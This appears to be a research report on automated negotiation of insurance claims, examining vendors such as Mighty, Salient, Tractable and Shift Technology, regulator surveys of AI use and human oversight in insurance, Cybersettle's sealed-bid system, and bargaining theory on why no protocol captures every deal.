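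Joshua Schwadron, the founder of Mighty, writes in *AI-to-AI Claims Settlement* that the company has completed the first motor injury settlements that an AI agent handled from start to finish, with no lawyer and nobody at Mighty involved in the negotiation. Mighty's *Is Your Insurance Offer Fair?* (2026) named two customers, who settled for $8,500 and $5,500. LawNext reported "multiple" settlements but no total. Mighty does not say how many negotiations failed, what the insurers first offered, or what a human negotiator would have obtained for the same injuries.

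The settled cases were probably also easy ones. Mighty's *Technology, Legal Ethics, and the Future of Personal Injury* explains that the company accepts only motor accident claims, and that its software refers a much larger share of them to lawyers than the company expects it to in future. This is a sensible way to start, but it means that two small settlements are weak evidence of how the software would handle a disputed accident or a lasting injury.

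Schwadron has described these negotiations as AI against AI. He told Morgan (2026), in *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?*, that insurers "often send us a disclosure" that an AI agent may have generated their responses. If he is right, some of these exchanges were between AI agents and would be the closest thing to a live case in insurance. But the disclosure doesn't prove this, because an insurer could put the same notice on every email, including one in which a program acknowledges the demand and an adjuster sets the figure. Schwadron does not name the insurers or say what their software was allowed to decide.

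By November 2026, Mighty was describing a more modest service. In May, it had promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to tell users what their claim was worth and to negotiate "a settlement for you to approve". In its page for adjusters, *A well-handled claim is better for everyone*, Mighty now says that it does not value claims and that claims professionals still decide liability, coverage and settlement. According to its *Accident?* page, Mighty deals with the insurer in some cases and in others drafts the papers for the user to send. It also tells users there, "We can't tell you if an offer is fair". The customers' testimonials no longer include the sums.

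Mighty gives no reason for the change. LawNext had pointed out in January that people might ask whether the company was practising law without a licence, and Schwadron answered then that it used only software to negotiate. Mighty may have stopped putting a value on claims to lower the legal risk, but this is a guess.

Mighty now relies on lawyers, rather than its own estimate, to test an offer. An ordinary injury lawyer takes about a third of the whole settlement, so a claimant with an offer of $10,000 gains only if the lawyer can raise it above $15,000. (Mighty wrongly states that a $3,333 fee on a $10,000 settlement leaves the claimant with less than $6,500. The correct figure is $6,667.) Lawyers in Mighty's network take a share only of what they add to the offer. In an example on the later version of Mighty's *Is Your Insurance Offer Fair?*, a lawyer raises a $10,000 offer to $12,000,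 earns $667 and leaves the claimant with $11,333.

This is a good deal for the claimant if a lawyer takes the case. The insurer also has a reason to make a decent offer early, since Mighty tells adjusters that lawyers will see the file. But if the extra $2,000 took ten hours of work, the lawyer would earn about $67 an hour, and many would decline. Mighty tells claimants that if no lawyer is interested, that is useful information about the offer. For a claim worth $8,500, it may mean only that the shortfall is too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

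On the claimant's side, settlements need the claimant's prior approval, and a lawyer carries out exception review when the software refers a case. The claimant may never have seen an injury claim before and no longer gets a valuation from Mighty to compare with the offer. On the insurer's side, Mighty's page for adjusters implies that a claims professional gives prior approval, but it is unknown whether an adjuster approved the $8,500 and $5,500 settlements.

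### Salient, which disputes the value of written-off cars

Car lenders also bargain with insurers, in much larger numbers. Suppose a driver owes $15,000 on a car that is not worth repairing after an accident, and the insurer puts the car's actual cash value (its market value just before the accident) at $12,000. The insurer pays the lender $12,000, and the driver still owes $3,000 unless GAP cover, a separate product, pays the shortfall. If someone persuades the insurer that the car was worth $15,000, the payout covers the whole loan.

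Salient, an American start-up whose main business is automating calls to borrowers, also sells software that pursues claims with insurers over written-off cars. Lazarus (2025), in *How Salient, an AI loan processing startup valued at $500 million*, reported that Salient worked with more than five of the ten largest car lenders. Salient's *Flyn* describes the claims software, an agent of the same name. Flyn reads the insurer's settlement letter and appraisal report, checks the state of the claim, chooses the next action, carries it out, observes the result and repeats. It can dispute a valuation, chase a reply, track legal deadlines or file a GAP claim. The record of its steps also serves as an audit log.

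In a case study of the lender American Credit Acceptance, Salient reports more than 400 of these claims a month and a 30% rise in settlements. In another, on Westlake Financial, it reports an average increase in vehicle value of more than 25%. On its product page, Salient measures the gain against the insurer's first offer, but people can improve on first offers too. A 25% increase on a first offer of $12,000 would be $3,000, but if a lender's staff used to get 10% more, the software added only $1,800 of that. Salient says most lenders lack the staff to dispute every offer, so for many claims the fair comparison may be with no negotiation. It does not say whether the averages include claims on which the insurer refused to raise its offer.

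Independent evidence suggests that some first offers are too low. *Missouri warns auto insurers* (Romero, 2026) reports that the state issued a bulletin on valuation software on 17 March. The software starts from the prices of similar cars and adjusts for differences. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance warns that an insurer may choose a starting value that already includes a deduction for wear, and the claims handler may then deduct for wear again. If both deductions are $600 for the same stained seats, the owner loses $1,200 instead of $600. The software can also miss a dealer's trim package. An agent that checks every valuation report for such errors could find many that a busy lender would overlook.

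The bulletin also tells insurers to avoid changing values through "haggling", because the results are subjective and may be unfair. By that standard, an insurer should raise an offer in response to new evidence, such as a photograph of leather seats, but not in response to repeated emails. Salient does not say how much of the 25% or 30% came from correcting errors and how much from persistence.

Lenders' bargaining power also depends on the policy. Many motor policies let the policyholder demand an independent appraisal if they disagree with the insurer about value. *Can a lienholder dispute an insurer's valuation of a totaled car?* (Wilson, 2025) describes a March 2025 decision in which the Arizona Court of Appeals held that one lender had no contractual right to demand an appraisal, although the policy entitled it to the proceeds. Flyn tracks the time limits for appraisals, but a lender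 in that position could only try to persuade the insurer.

On the lender's side, human review seems to have moved from approving actions beforehand towards checking only exceptions. In an earlier description, Salient wrote that Flyn suggests counteroffers and writes call scripts "where humans need to step in", and both case studies list the product as a "Total Loss Copilot". Salient's current page describes it as a single autonomous agent and says that consequential actions pass through human checks "that the agent itself raises". Salient does not list these actions. Because the agent raises the checks, a settlement letter that it misreads may never reach a person. A lender could avoid this by having ordinary code stop every acceptance below a set figure, like the hard stops in Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting prototype. Flyn deals with the insurer's adjusters and appraisers, but Salient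 does not describe how they approve a higher value.

Some insurers have automated the opposite side of this negotiation. Verisk's *Intelligent Vehicle Inspection* describes software that uses a driver's photographs to decide within 60 seconds whether to repair or write off a car. If the car is written off, a valuation tool generates an offer, and the driver can accept it and finish the process in under 20 minutes. In Britain, Laird Assessors' *Total Loss Solutions* offers insurers a chatbot that agrees the car's value with the policyholder and succeeds more than 85% of the time without human help. Laird does not define success, which presumably includes cases where a policyholder accepts the first figure because they need the money for another car. The insurer's staff may handle only the remaining 15% or so, a form of exception review triggered by the policyholder's refusal. The policyholder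 has prior approval but no tool like Flyn to check the figure.

### Tractable and claims between insurers

When one insurer recovers money from another, both have trained staff who handle such disputes every day. Tractable's software helps the insurer that receives the demand. According to Tractable's *Use Subrogation to automate third party claim settlement*, an adjuster uploads the demand and the damage photographs, and the software compares the repair bill with its own assessment. It then takes less than a minute to fill in a "contention report", which lists the items to dispute and their cost.

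If a driver is hit from behind at a red light, the driver's insurer might demand $9,000 for the repair, including $900 for a bumper from the car's manufacturer. If the other insurer's standard allows only $500 for an alternative part, the software's report flags the $400 difference. An adjuster, not the software, then negotiates with the first insurer by phone.

Human review varies with the demand. Tractable says adjusters can rely on the AI to approve most claims quickly and flag the exceptions. If a bill is disputed, an adjuster reviews the report before the insurer replies. If a bill matches the standard, people may be only slightly involved, which looks more like exception review. On the side demanding payment, an adjuster decides whether to accept a reduced amount, at least in the negotiations Tractable describes.

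The insurer also calibrates the software to its own payment standards, much as Allstate tuned Colossus. An insurer could set them too low, but it would soon face the same company in a similar dispute with the roles reversed, and that company could respond in kind. A person claiming for a single neck injury has no such recourse. This makes subrogation a relatively safe place to automate bargaining, and the sums are small enough that both sides want to avoid a phone call.

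### Shift Technology's five levels

Shift Technology, which sells claims and fraud software to insurers, has proposed a scale for how much such systems do on their own. Shift's *ARISE* (2026) bases this scale on the levels carmakers use for self-driving vehicles. The table adds the form of human review each level implies and the status Shift gave in May 2026 for two kinds of motor claim.

| Level | What the software does | Human review | Motor subrogation | Motor injuries |
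|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers | Answers a handler's questions from the file | A person does the work | In production | In production |
| 2. Recommends | Suggests the next steps | A person decides on each step | In production | In production |
| 3. Initiates | Prepares the whole decision | Prior approval, with one click | Planned for 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
| 4. Solves | Completes the claim | Exception review and audit | No date | No date |
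| 5. Exceeds | Completes the claim better than the top 1% of people | Exception review and audit | No date | No date |

The scale combines who approves a decision with how good the decision is. At level 4, people no longer approve each claim. Level 5 differs in that the system is said to outperform the insurer's best adjusters, which the insurer could verify only by comparing many results from both.

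Shift says it has level 4 in production for simpler work, including glass repairs, and that the software is right at least 99% of the time. An insurer with 50,000 such claims a year could therefore have up to 500 errors. If auditors checked a random 1% of the claims, they would expect to find about five of those errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 495 customers would have to notice the mistakes themselves.

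The most detailed case is an injury claim against an American insurer whose policyholder had caused a collision at a crossroads. On 6 April 2026, a law firm sent the insurer a 112-page demand for $168,000, with ten days to respond. Shift's software found a note that the other driver had been speeding, and an examiner approved a plan to gather evidence. The software collected the police report and traffic-camera footage, which supported cutting the policyholder's share of the blame from 100% to 75%. It also flagged that the claimant said the injury had ruled out a golf competition, while the medical records showed no physical restrictions on the day of the competition. The insurer offered $87,360 on 12 April, and the claimant's side accepted two days later.

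If the offer was 75% of the assessed damages, the insurer valued the injury at about $116,500. The lower share of blame then accounts for $42,000 of the reduction and the lower valuation for the other $38,640. Finding the speeding evidence was useful, since a hurried adjuster might have missed it. But Shift counts the full $80,640 difference between demand and settlement as a saving, even though opening demands are usually inflated. In the ordinary haggling Nolo describes, a claimant who asks for $60,000 may settle at $35,000, or 58% of the demand, with no software involved. This claim settled at 52%. The quick acceptance could even mean the insurer offered more than it needed to.

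A human examiner separately approved the summary of the demand, the evidence plan, the valuation and the final offer. This is a stronger form of prior approval than a single click at the end, because the examiner could correct an early mistake before later steps relied on it. Someone at the claimant's law firm accepted the offer, but Shift does not say how the firm reviewed it.

Shift calls this claim an example of level 3 "in production", although its table lists level 3 for injuries as planned for 2026. One customer may have started using it early. Shift also says in the document that its agents work at level 4 on virtually all types of claim, which contradicts the table. The table is probably the safer guide for an insurer deciding what to buy.

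Shift then reran the same claim as a level 5 simulation, with no human checks. The software made the same $87,360 offer, and the simulated claimant accepted it. The simulation was unlikely to end differently, since the real examiner had approved the plan and the offer. The simulation shows that the software can carry out the steps in order. To learn what the examiner contributes, Shift would need to run many claims with and without the examiner, including some in which the examiner had rejected the software's proposal.

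Shift Technology's *Precision recovery* (July 2026) applies the levels to recovering the cost of water damage. In one scenario, a dishwasher leak in Virginia causes $10,000 of damage and the manufacturer rejects the demand. The software recommends giving up because a lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered, and an examiner makes the decision. In another, the software traces a burst sprinkler pipe in Manhattan, which looks like an ordinary frozen pipe, to badly mixed antifreeze. Shift labels this second scenario level 4, but at the end the software only recommends a settlement strategy.

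In the third and most automated scenario, a new house in Grafton, Massachusetts, floods after a water supply failure. The software serves formal notice on the town, sends a demand, compares the counteroffer with limits set by the insurer and accepts it. It then allocates the money, sends the finance team a request to return the homeowner's deductible and closes the file. Nobody at the insurer approves the settlement. Shift calls this level "ambitious now", and its May table has no date for levels 4 or 5 in any kind of subrogation. The Grafton case is best read as a demonstration. The product on sale is less autonomous. Shift Technology's *Shift Subrogation* describes software that writes demands to support negotiations and is "Human-in-the-loop by design".

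The limits matter a great deal in such a design. An insurer might authorise the software to accept any offer of at least 80% of its demand. On a demand of $50,000, the software would accept $40,000 at once, even if the town would have paid $47,000 after another letter. The insurer would lose $7,000, and an auditor who checked only whether the software had stayed within its limits would find nothing wrong.

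### Commercial claims

None of these companies describes a broker's software negotiating a commercial claim for a client. Mighty handles only motor injuries, while Tractable and Shift work for insurers. Salient comes closest because its software represents one business against another, but the two usually dispute a single figure that both can compare with advertised prices.

A commercial claim can involve much more. If one of the food manufacturer's factories burned down, its broker might have to argue about whether an exclusion applied, how long the factory would have taken to reopen and how much profit it would have made in the meantime. None of these can be settled by looking up advertised prices. The broker would also be negotiating with a lead insurer whose decision might bind several others, and would hope to place next year's business with that same insurer. A program could still help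 by assembling the accounts and repair invoices, as similar programs already do for injury claims.

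## What surveys say about use and human involvement

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have asked insurers how much they leave to software. Most of the insurers that replied use AI, usually to help a person decide, although in underwriting the software often decides by itself. The surveys are a useful check on vendors' accounts because regulators asked many firms the same questions, including firms with disappointing systems. However, the answers are self-reported.

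### Whether a model decides, recommends or informs

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has surveyed American insurers one line of business at a time. It asked whether their models automate a decision without human intervention, augment a person's decision by recommending an answer, or only support the person with information.

Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reported the answers of 194 home insurers in August 2023. Ten states ran the survey under their legal powers to examine insurers, and limited it to companies with at least $50 million in home insurance premium nationally. About 70% used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, so this figure could include insurers with no AI at all. Reported use was lower in every department, including claims (54%) and underwriting (47%).

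People still made most claims decisions. The most common uses of models were sorting incoming claims and subrogation, at 44 insurers each, and more than 60% of those models made a recommendation to a person. Thirty-six insurers used models to assess photographs of damage, and most of these models only supplied information. Only two insurers used a model to decide how much to pay.

Car insurers had gone further, and one likely reason is that a damaged car, unlike a damaged kitchen, has many close equivalents with known prices. According to Hilton's *NAIC Survey* (2023), 50 car insurers used models to determine settlement amounts and nine to approve claims, but none to deny claims. The count of 50 does not show who made the final decision on the amount. An insurer with a program like Colossus might reasonably include itself even if an adjuster made every offer.

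Underwriting was more automated. About half of the models that 91 home insurers used for it automated the decision, about a third supported a person, and about a sixth recommended an answer. Gaffney cautioned that some detailed survey answers on underwriting were less credible because insurers reported fewer advanced models for it.

One of the main underwriting uses was also defined awkwardly, combining "automated denial" with inputs into denials that were not automated. For example, two insurers might use software that finds missing tiles in photographs of roofs. Both would report the same use even if one automatically sent the homeowner a refusal and the other passed the photograph to an underwriter to decide. The insurers' answers on the level of decision-making should distinguish these cases, but Gaffney's summary gives those levels only for underwriting models as a whole.

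A homeowner who received such a refusal might not know which data lay behind it. Fewer than 10% of the insurers said they told customers more about the data than the law requires. Many did not say whether customers could challenge or correct their data beyond the processes in federal credit-reporting law. Of those that answered, 60% said customers could do so for pricing and underwriting, and slightly under half said so for claims. Limited disclosure limits review on appeal, since people rarely dispute data they don't know about, such as a photograph of their roof.

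The survey probably understates overall automation because the regulators asked only about "more advanced" models, not the older statistical formulas that still set most home insurance prices. A website that puts a customer's answers into such a formula can return a quote without an underwriter, but the survey excludes it.

Life insurers described a similar division of labour in late 2023. Baker Tilly's *NAIC survey reveals continued growth of AI* reports that 58% of 161 companies used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Their models generally augmented decisions in marketing but automated them in underwriting, pricing and risk management. This survey, too, covered only large companies, with at least $250 million in life premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*.

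The newest NAIC survey, published in May 2025, covers 93 health insurers in 16 states and found that 84% of the insurers used AI. The 84% is not comparable with the 70% for home insurers because it counts only companies that already use AI, though NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) explains that it also includes simpler statistical models. Among companies selling individual medical cover, 68% used or were exploring AI for prior authorization, in which the insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it, according to *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The NAIC's press release mentions "human oversight integrated into AI-driven decision-making", which could mean that a nurse reads every request or that a manager reads a monthly summary.

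### The British figure of 2%

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026, is more recent but covers the whole financial sector. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers and other firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. Participation was voluntary (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply.

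Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. The regulators also asked how much freedom the agents had, and a firm could give more than one answer:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
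| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Outside the 2%, which is about two firms, agents may still take some actions that no person approves. An insurer whose agent accepts any subrogation offer above a set limit, as in Shift's Grafton scenario, would fall in the 46%, although nobody there approves the individual settlements. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, so most of the 46% probably use them for more routine work.

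In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in November 2024, 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. The regulators described 24% of those uses as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions but left "critical or ambiguous" ones to human oversight. If the 24% is a share of the 55%, as the wording suggests, about 13% of all uses were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

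The 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether autonomy has grown. Neither is a share of decisions, which would matter more to customers. For example, an insurer might have nine AI systems that each help staff with 100 decisions a year, and a tenth that issues 100,000 quotes by itself. Just 10% of its systems would be fully automated, but the tenth system would make more than 99% of the decisions.

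Insurers are also hard to isolate in these results. The 2024 edition's section on automated decisions gives only combined figures for all sectors, and DIGIT's account of the 2026 results does not separate insurers from banks. The 2024 edition does report that 95% of the 19 insurers in its sample used AI, the highest rate of any sector, and that general insurance was among the areas with the most uses that firms rated as highly material, meaning important to the business.

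In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% had it of systems from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For supplied systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems, close to the 42% of models that American home insurers obtained from third parties. An adjuster who approves a settlement range from a purchased program may therefore work for a company that cannot fully explain how the program reached it. DIGIT adds that 94% of firms had a company-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

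### Generative AI in European insurance

The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), published on 2 February 2026, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) puts their share of the European Union's premiums at about 80%, so the sample is much broader than the 19 insurers in the British survey. EIOPA's survey is also more relevant because it covers only insurers, but EIOPA asked them only about generative AI, which produces text or images. The results would not include a conventional model that prices motor policies without an underwriter.

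According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 65% of the insurers surveyed had implemented generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. About 64% of the uses they reported were internal, such as extracting data from documents or supporting decisions, and the other 36% were customer-facing. Most uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, in which a company tests whether an idea works. Lehtmets reports that 75% of customer-facing uses were at this stage.

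EIOPA launched the survey in May 2025, so the results may already be well out of date. GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption* quotes EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, welcoming a gradual expansion "with strong human oversight". The article also reports that insurers are keeping "humans in the loop" for now, before they move to more autonomous systems. An insurer can sincerely aim to keep humans involved and still have nobody look at most of its results.

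### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Under any of the four arrangements below, an insurer that values 1,000 written-off cars a month with the help of software could answer yes if a questionnaire asked whether it kept a human in the loop. The staff times assume ten minutes to value or check a car properly and two minutes to approve a figure on a screen. The last two columns show how the insurer would probably answer the regulators' more precise questions.

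| Arrangement | Staff time per month | NAIC | Bank of England and FCA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adjuster values every car after reading the software's list of similar cars | 167 hours | Supports | Decision support |
| An adjuster approves or changes the software's figure for every car | 33 hours | Augments | Decision support |
| The software makes 900 offers itself and passes 100 unusual cars to an adjuster | 17 hours | Automates most, augments some | Conditional autonomy |
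| The software makes every offer, and an auditor later checks 20 | 3 hours | Automates | Action within predefined rules |

The amount of human work differs by a factor of 50 between the top and bottom rows. The NAIC's categories distinguish the arrangements fairly well, except that an insurer using exception review would have to choose between two answers. The British categories group an adjuster who values every car with one who approves a figure every two minutes. Neither survey would show whether the adjuster in the second row ever changes a figure.

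A better question would be how many results the software produced in a year, how many a person saw before they took effect, and how many that person changed. If the adjuster in the second row had changed 80 of 12,000 valuations, for example, regulators would at least have a starting point for further questions. American regulators may collect some of this information in future. According to minutes of a July 2025 meeting, the NAIC (2025) was preparing a set of questions for insurers that covers the level of human involvement in high-risk models.

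### Figures for London placement, from a company that sells the remedy

The NAIC's surveys cover car, home, life and health insurance, but not the large commercial risks that brokers and underwriters negotiate most. Artificial's research arm, AgLabs, has published figures on those risks from a survey of people in the London market. It reported in February 2026 that 88% of submissions are not "decision-ready" when they first reach an underwriter, that 64% of complex risks need six or more emails or calls before the underwriter can release a quote, and that 81% of teams waste significant time collecting and correcting data by hand.

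Artificial sells software for this problem and ran the survey itself. Its announcement omits the number of respondents and the wording of the questions, and the answers may be estimates rather than counts from respondents' inboxes. The results also depend heavily on what "decision-ready" means. The food manufacturer's submission might not qualify because it is missing the date of the last sprinkler test, which a broker could supply in one email, or the entire record of past losses, which might take weeks to supply.

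It is plausible that incomplete submissions are common, since underwriters routinely have to ask for more information. The figures give much weaker support to the claim that software agents would remove the delay, because an agent cannot send a document, such as a sprinkler certificate, if it does not exist. Some of the six exchanges may also be useful to the underwriter, who can learn from a phone call how seriously the client takes fire safety.

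### Negotiation between firms' software

None of these surveys appears to include a question about whether a firm's software negotiates with another firm's software. The regulators' categories describe activity within one company. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. An insurer might use that category for an agent that negotiates with a claimant's agent, as well as for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. Negotiation between a broker's agent and an underwriter's agent would fit the category even less well, because neither party is the other's customer.

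The surveys cannot confirm or rule out agent-to-agent exchanges in insurance, partly because of whom they sampled. The NAIC and EIOPA surveyed insurers, so they would learn about a broker's software only if an insurer knew it was dealing with a program and had somewhere to report it. Neither sample included Mighty's users or the car lenders that use Salient.

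## What bargaining theory and market simulations predict

By 1983, long before any insurer tried automated bargaining, economists had worked out some of what it can and cannot achieve. Their results apply to both people and software, including systems that no survey has counted. This section starts with sealed-bid settlement of claims, because insurers used it for years and its rule is simple enough to analyse.

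### Cybersettle's sealed bids

Cybersettle, a New York company, processed its first online claim in about 1998. Its patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2001), describes how the system works. The insurer enters up to three offers. The claimant's lawyer agrees to be bound by the result and enters up to three demands. Neither side sees the other's figures. The computer compares the first offer with the first demand. If the offer equals or exceeds the demand, the insurer pays the demand. If the offer is lower but is at least 70% of the demand, or within $5,000 of it, the claim settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the computer deletes that pair and compares the next. The parties can agree on other percentages and amounts.

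Suppose a claimant and an insurer choose a stricter version, in which the claim settles at the midpoint once the gap is within 10% of the demand:

| Round | Demand | Offer | Gap | Largest gap allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $6,000 | No settlement |
| 2 | $50,000 | $33,000 | $17,000 | $5,000 | No settlement |
| 3 | $42,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $4,200 | Settled at $41,000 |

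Failed rounds stay secret, but a claimant can work out the insurer's offer in the last round from the settlement amount. For example, a claimant who demanded $42,000 and receives $41,000 can tell that the insurer offered $40,000. One injured driver has no use for this information, but a law firm that brings 50 claims a year against the same insurer could learn where the insurer's final offers tend to fall.

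Under Cybersettle's 70% rule, this claim would also settle at $41,000. But if the insurer had offered $35,000 instead of $33,000 in the second round, the offer would have been exactly 70% of the demand, and the claim would have settled at $42,500, which is $2,500 more than the highest offer the insurer entered. Burchetta and Brofman anticipated this and included a calculator that shows insurers their exposure. For example, an offer of $70,000 can lead to a payment of $85,000.

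An insurer whose real limit is $85,000 should therefore offer no more than $70,000. Likewise, a claimant who needs at least $85,000 should demand at least $100,000. If they enter $70,000 and $100,000, the claim settles at $85,000, just as it would have if both had entered $85,000 under a rule with no tolerance. Parties who understand the tolerance can thus enter tougher figures and cancel out its apparent benefit of rescuing deals that would narrowly fail.

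Both sides had agreed to accept the result of the comparison, so people had to do all their checking beforehand and nobody could approve the settlement figure itself before it became binding.

### Cybersettle's record and fate

Cybersettle's own figures suggest substantial use. Claims Journal's *Cybersettle Secures Patents in Australia, Singapore* (2003) gives the company's estimate of about half a billion dollars in settlements. By December 2004 it had processed 100,000 transactions, according to Claims Journal's *Cybersettle Reaches 100,000th Transaction* (2004), and claimants' lawyers took part in almost half of the online offers that the other side started. In a lawsuit begun that year, the company reported more than 90,000 transactions and more than $600 million in settlements. If every transaction was a settlement, the average was about $6,700, so most of the claims were probably small.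 Cybersettle did not say how many claims failed after all three rounds, so these figures cannot show how well the rule worked.

Cybersettle sued the National Arbitration Forum, which administered disputes over no-fault motor injury cover in New Jersey and expected about 20,000 cases a year. The Forum also offered sealed bidding. Judge Cooper (2006), in *Cybersettle, Inc. v. National Arbitration Forum, Inc*, held that two versions of the Forum's system infringed Cybersettle's patent and barred the Forum from infringing it. The Forum had already moved to a version with a single round and no second attempt. An appeals court upheld the patent the next year but sent the infringement question back to the lower court, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Appeals Court Upholds Cybersettle Patent* (2007). The dispute may have discouraged other firms from offering several rounds.

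Cybersettle then tried to broaden its market. PropertyCasualty360's *New Cybersettle Program Handles Claim Disputes* (2007) describes a version for claimants without lawyers and for cases with several defendants. The defendants could make a joint offer while negotiating their shares among themselves. An undated entry by the IT History Society describes a settlement and payment platform for insurers, healthcare and the public sector. Slashdot's software directory lists Cybersettle as a blind-bidding product that uses AI, but a listing is poor evidence that insurers still use it.

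Online dispute resolution as a whole fell short of early hopes. Colin Rule, who ran it for eBay and PayPal, recalls in ABA Journal's *Settling It on the Web* that in about 2000, people expected a kiosk outside every court. The field seemed to fail after the dot-com bust, although large companies later built online dispute resolution into their own services.

### Why both sides shade their bids

Even without a tolerance, a sealed-bid rule gives both sides a reason to hide their true limits. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a one-round rule in which a seller and a buyer each name a price in secret. They trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and the sale price is the midpoint of the two. An injured person who settles is in effect selling the right to sue, so the claimant is the seller and the insurer is the buyer.

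(Burchetta and Brofman's rule is slightly different, because the insurer pays the demand when the figures cross. Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes Cybersettle as using the midpoint there too, so the company may have changed its practice.)

Suppose the claimant would accept $30,000 and knows only that the insurer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100,000. The insurer offers its true limit, and if that is at least as much as the demand, they settle at the midpoint between the two. If the claimant honestly demands $30,000, they settle 70% of the time at an average of $47,500. The claimant's average gain, counting failures as zero, is 70% of $17,500, or $12,250. If the claimant demands $50,000, they settle only 50% of the time, but at an average of $62,500, so the average gain rises to $16,250. The claimant therefore gains more on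 average by exaggerating, even though doing so prevents some settlements that would have benefited both sides.

The insurer has the same incentive to offer too little, and each side has to allow for the other's shading. In the simplest version of the model, both reservation values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the claimant's minimum is *c* and the insurer's maximum is *v*, there is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, with these bids:

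- The claimant demands 2*c*/3 + 1/4.
- The insurer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

The two sides settle when the insurer's offer, 2*v*/3 + 1/12, is at least the claimant's demand, 2*c*/3 + 1/4. This simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4, so the insurer's maximum (*v*) must exceed the claimant's minimum (*c*) by at least a quarter of the whole range. On a scale of $100,000, a claimant with a minimum of $30,000 demands $45,000, and an insurer with a maximum of $40,000 offers $35,000. They fail to settle, although both would have accepted any figure between $30,000 and $40,000. If the insurer's maximum were $60,000, it would offer $48,333 and they would settle at the midpoint, about $46,667.

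The lost deals are the least valuable ones. If *d* is the gain from a deal, its probability density is 1 − *d* for values of *d* from 0 to 1. Perfect bargaining would produce an average gain of ∫*d*(1 − *d*)d*d* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In equilibrium, only deals with a gain of at least 1/4 go through, so the average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, so the parties capture about 84% of the possible gains even though they complete only 56% of the worthwhile deals. If one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they would capture 75% of the possible gains.

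The model has many other equilibria, and real limits are not spread evenly over a range, so the exact fractions are not forecasts for car accident claims. But the incentive to shade does not depend on limits being evenly spread.

### Why no protocol can find every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no rule can capture all of the missing 5/32. Their theorem assumes one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows their own reservation value but only the probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so a deal would sometimes benefit both sides and sometimes not. Both parties care only about their expected gain, either can refuse to take part, and nobody else puts in money.

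Under those conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties make every deal that would benefit them both and no others. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no procedure can achieve more than 27/32 of the possible gains from trade, on average, in the uniform case. Researchers need experiments to find out whether language-model agents come close to that limit.

The proof covers every procedure, including months of emails, because it uses the revelation principle. Any negotiation can be replaced by a neutral program to which each side reports its limit, and which then plays that side's best strategy for that limit in the original negotiation. The outcome is the same if both sides report truthfully, and neither gains by lying, because the strategies already include any bluffing that would help. So proving that no program of this kind can find every deal is enough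 to prove that no negotiation can.

A program can find every possible deal, but only with a subsidy. It could charge the insurer the claimant's minimum and pay the claimant the insurer's maximum. Neither side could then improve its price by misreporting its limit, so both would tell the truth. If the claimant's minimum were $30,000 and the insurer's maximum were $40,000, the insurer would pay $30,000, the claimant would receive $40,000, and someone else would have to supply the other $10,000. In the uniform example, the subsidy would equal all the gains from bargaining, an average of $16,667 per claim, including claims that don't settle.

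More capable software doesn't remove this problem from a claims protocol. Even if two language-model agents exchanged 500 messages in a minute and never misstated what their owners had told them, the insurer would still have a reason to tell its agent that the limit was $35,000 when it was really $40,000. A vendor that promises a settlement whenever one is possible must be relying on something outside the theorem's assumptions.

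There are several legitimate ways to do that. If both sides know that a trial would cost each of them $20,000, they may be certain that some range of settlements is better for both than going to court, and a fixed figure inside that range would always work. Arbitration removes the right to walk away. Software can reduce the amount of private information. Once two insurers have the same photographs and the same list of parts prices, they have much less to hide about a damaged bumper. In injury claims, the two sides' limits are also not fully independent, because both depend on what a court would probably award.

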